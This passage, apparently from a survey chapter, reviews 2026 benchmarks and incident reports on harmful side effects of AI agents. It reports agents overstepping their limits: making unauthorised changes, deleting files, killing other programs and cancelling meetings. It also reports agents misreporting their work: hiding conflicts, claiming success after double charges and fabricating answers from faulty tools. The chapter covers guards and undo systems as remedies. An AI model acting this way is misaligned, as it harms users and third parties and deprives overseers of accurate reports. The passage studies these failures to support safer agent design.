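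In the household tasks, Li and colleagues also separated safety conditions that applied during the work from those that applied at the end. One Qwen model met 74% of the final conditions but only 9% of those that applied during the work. A check of the final state alone, like the one restore makes, would miss most of that model's violations.

BeSafe-Bench represents each environment as deterministic, and Li and colleagues isolated every task from the others. The harm in these tests therefore came from the agents' choices, not from chance or other people's actions.

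Newer models complete far more tasks but aren't necessarily safe. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that write and run computer commands, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In one task, the user wanted a script that appends one file to another without duplicating the content if it runs twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file after copying it, which the user had not asked for.

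On average, the four models completed 95% of the 150 tasks, but only 37% of them without causing the harm that the test was designed to detect. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, completing 45% safely. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks in which a weaker agent had already done harm, so these figures do not measure how often coding agents do harm in ordinary use. They had people review 25 of the selected tasks, and the reviewers judged four invalid. If the same share of the whole benchmark were invalid, and every invalid task had counted as a harm, the models would still have done harm while completing about half of the valid tasks.

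*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower rates for 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers wrote down a set A of changes that the request authorises. If W is the set of changes the agent makes, its unauthorised changes are

W \ A,

apart from a few exceptions for routine bookkeeping. This treats everything as protected unless the user has permitted a change, much as Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot does.

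The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate varied from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks. The models did worst on ambiguous requests. For example, if a user asked an agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and there were two such emails, the agent was instructed to ask which one. The models acted without asking in 38.8% of ambiguous tasks. They made an unauthorised change in only 4.1% of the runs in which they achieved the goal of an unambiguous task.

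### Other people's work on the same computer

Weld and Etzioni's (1994) disk agent had the disk to itself. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that share a computer or another resource with work already in progress. Its opening example closely resembles the 1994 scenario. An agent has to install a package, finds the disk full and clears the Downloads folder, which deletes a large dataset that another agent has just finished downloading.

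The benchmark contains 268 conflicts over resources such as disk space, graphics processors and meeting rooms. The researchers included each conflict only after confirming that the new task worked when the resource was free, was blocked or slowed by the existing task, and worked again once the existing task released the resource. A separate program checked whether the existing task was still healthy at the end.

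Across 17 models, agents completed the new task and made the existing one fail in 44.5% of runs. In one run, GPT-5.5 stopped a program that was using a graphics processor and started its own training job there. In another, Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's recurring meeting to book the room for a client. In 31.9% of the runs where an agent completed the new task this way, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor its resolution in its final message.

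The rate applies only to situations with a conflict, and in some of these the two tasks could not run at the same time. A safe agent would then have to stop and ask, which would count as a failure in a test that measured only completion. Xie and colleagues also told agents not to affect existing tasks, which reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Giving agents permission to stop local processes increased the damage.

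### Commands with unknown results

The disk agent's backup command, described earlier, reported success even when it failed. A command can also report failure when it has worked. If an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer and gets no reply, the charge may or may not have gone through. Retrying may charge the customer twice, but giving up may leave the bill unpaid.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) introduces LIMBO, a test of whether agents duplicate an action when they can't tell if their request went through. It ran nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, through 25,930 episodes with instructions to do everything exactly once. When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, they caused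 a duplicate in 56% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra did so in 25% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose an agent sends a request to charge a customer at noon and gets no reply. The request may be lost, or it may be delayed and go through at 12:05. Until 12:05, the customer's account looks the same in both cases. If the agent always completes the charge within three minutes when a request is lost, it must resend by 12:03. It will therefore also resend when the request is only delayed, and the customer will pay twice. The agent could avoid this by waiting, but only if it knew the longest possible delay.

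The ability to check even made some agents less safe. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of requests when they could check them and there was no other protection against repetition. When the service gave them no way to check, they asked a human operator in 87% of episodes, and the rate of duplicates was only 13%. Across all models, the agent reported the task as complete in 90% of episodes with a duplicate.

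Agents may also accept bad information from a failed command. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident, made-up answer. This happened when the agent accepted the faulty data without first retrying. A planner with an explicit belief can assign a probability to a reading being faulty, but a language model may treat the reading as fact and base every later step on it.

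### Lost files outside the laboratory

Users have reported many cases like the disk agent's. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a coding assistant that deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and replaced them with 555 lines that did not work. This account is a user's report, which is weaker evidence than an investigation.

The coding assistant also failed at its task, whereas the softbot of 1994 did free the disk space. Keeping a copy of whatever the agent was about to remove would have protected the user in both cases.

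*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. In 39%, the agent deleted something, sometimes an entire drive. In 44%, it damaged files by writing to them, for example by replacing real content with placeholders or reducing files to zero bytes. Weld and Etzioni's example constraint would not prevent this second kind of damage, because exists(f) is still true after a file is overwritten or emptied. A designer would need another fluent to track whether the file's original contents survive.

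In one incident, an agent corrupted a settings file while installing software and then deleted the file, along with the user's access tokens. In 42% of the reports, the damage extended beyond the project the agent was working on, so a rule that protected only the project's files would not have prevented it.

### Checking commands before they run

One remedy is a separate program that sits between the language model and its tools and blocks dangerous commands, as a shield does. Li cites AgentSpec, which enforces user-written rules while an agent runs, but LIMBO did not test AgentSpec. Such a program can enforce a rule even when the language model does not follow its instructions, but someone first has to turn a request like "tidy up my calendar" into a precise rule.

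*Task Success Is Not Enough* illustrates this translation with sets of authorised changes. If the user writes "Move the Apr 22 review to 11am", the agent may change the time of that event but may not send new invitations to outside partners. The paper uses these sets to score agents after each run. A program could also use them to block unauthorised changes in advance, but somebody would have to supply a set for every request. People do not always agree on what a set should include. When three reviewers judged a sample of changes, a majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of 78, and for some other changes there was no clear majority.

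Instructing three models to get the user's confirmation first reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% on 115 of the office tasks. It also lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Li tested a more automatic check, called the guard. For each tool, it reads a short description of whether a command changes anything, whether repeating it is harmless and how to find out whether it worked. These descriptions provide some of the information that the 1994 planner got from its lists of effects. Before a command runs again after an unclear failure, the guard checks whether the first attempt worked. If it can't find out and a repeat could do harm, it blocks the command and tells the agent to ask a person.

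LIMBO also tested idempotency keys, which are labels that an agent attaches to requests so that a service carries out each request only once, however many copies arrive. The table shows how often four models caused a duplicate. Only a few services accepted keys in the first two columns of results.

| What went wrong | No guard | Guard | Keys for every risky request | Guard and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
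| The request worked but the reply was lost | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| The request worked but returned an error | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Only half of a batch went through | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The request arrived late | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The guard prevented every duplicate that an immediate check could reveal, but none of the others. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also found that checking before a retry significantly reduced duplicates in every setting it tested. Preventing duplicates from late and repeated requests requires the service itself to accept keys, which an agent's designer often can't arrange.

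Keys work only if the agent reuses the same one when it retries. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and a second, irrelevant one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models from the same family chose correctly every time. Software that attaches the original key automatically would remove this dependence on wording.

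### Undoing the damage

Another remedy is to let the agent act and reverse its mistakes afterwards, which revives the idea behind restore. Li describes several such systems. GoEX provides an undo feature and limits the damage an agent can do. SagaLLM and Atomix group actions into transactions or run compensating actions, such as a refund for a mistaken charge. AgentRewind can return to saved checkpoints of the agent's files and text, but it treats calls to outside services as irreversible. LIMBO did not measure how much harm these systems prevent.

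In the office tests, 169 of the 337 runs with unauthorised changes had effects visible outside the user's workspace, such as an email to a customer. A system that can reverse changes only inside the workspace could have fully repaired at most the other 168. It also can't make a leaked password secret again. A refund does not make a double charge harmless if the customer's account was overdrawn in the meantime, so LIMBO still counts a refunded charge as a duplicate.

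Undoing damage also requires someone to notice it while a good copy still exists. Agents' own reports are unreliable because agents often claimed success after charging a customer twice or stopping another program. A separate check of the files would be more reliable, but it has to distinguish unwanted changes from intended ones.

Restoring a shared disk to a checkpoint can cause a new side effect. Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint at noon, a colleague adds a chapter at 12:10, and the agent deletes the wrong file at 12:20. Restoring the whole disk to its noon state brings the file back but erases the chapter. To avoid this, the system must record which changes the agent made and reverse only those. If the colleague has since edited a file that the agent also changed, that record is not enough to decide which version to keep.
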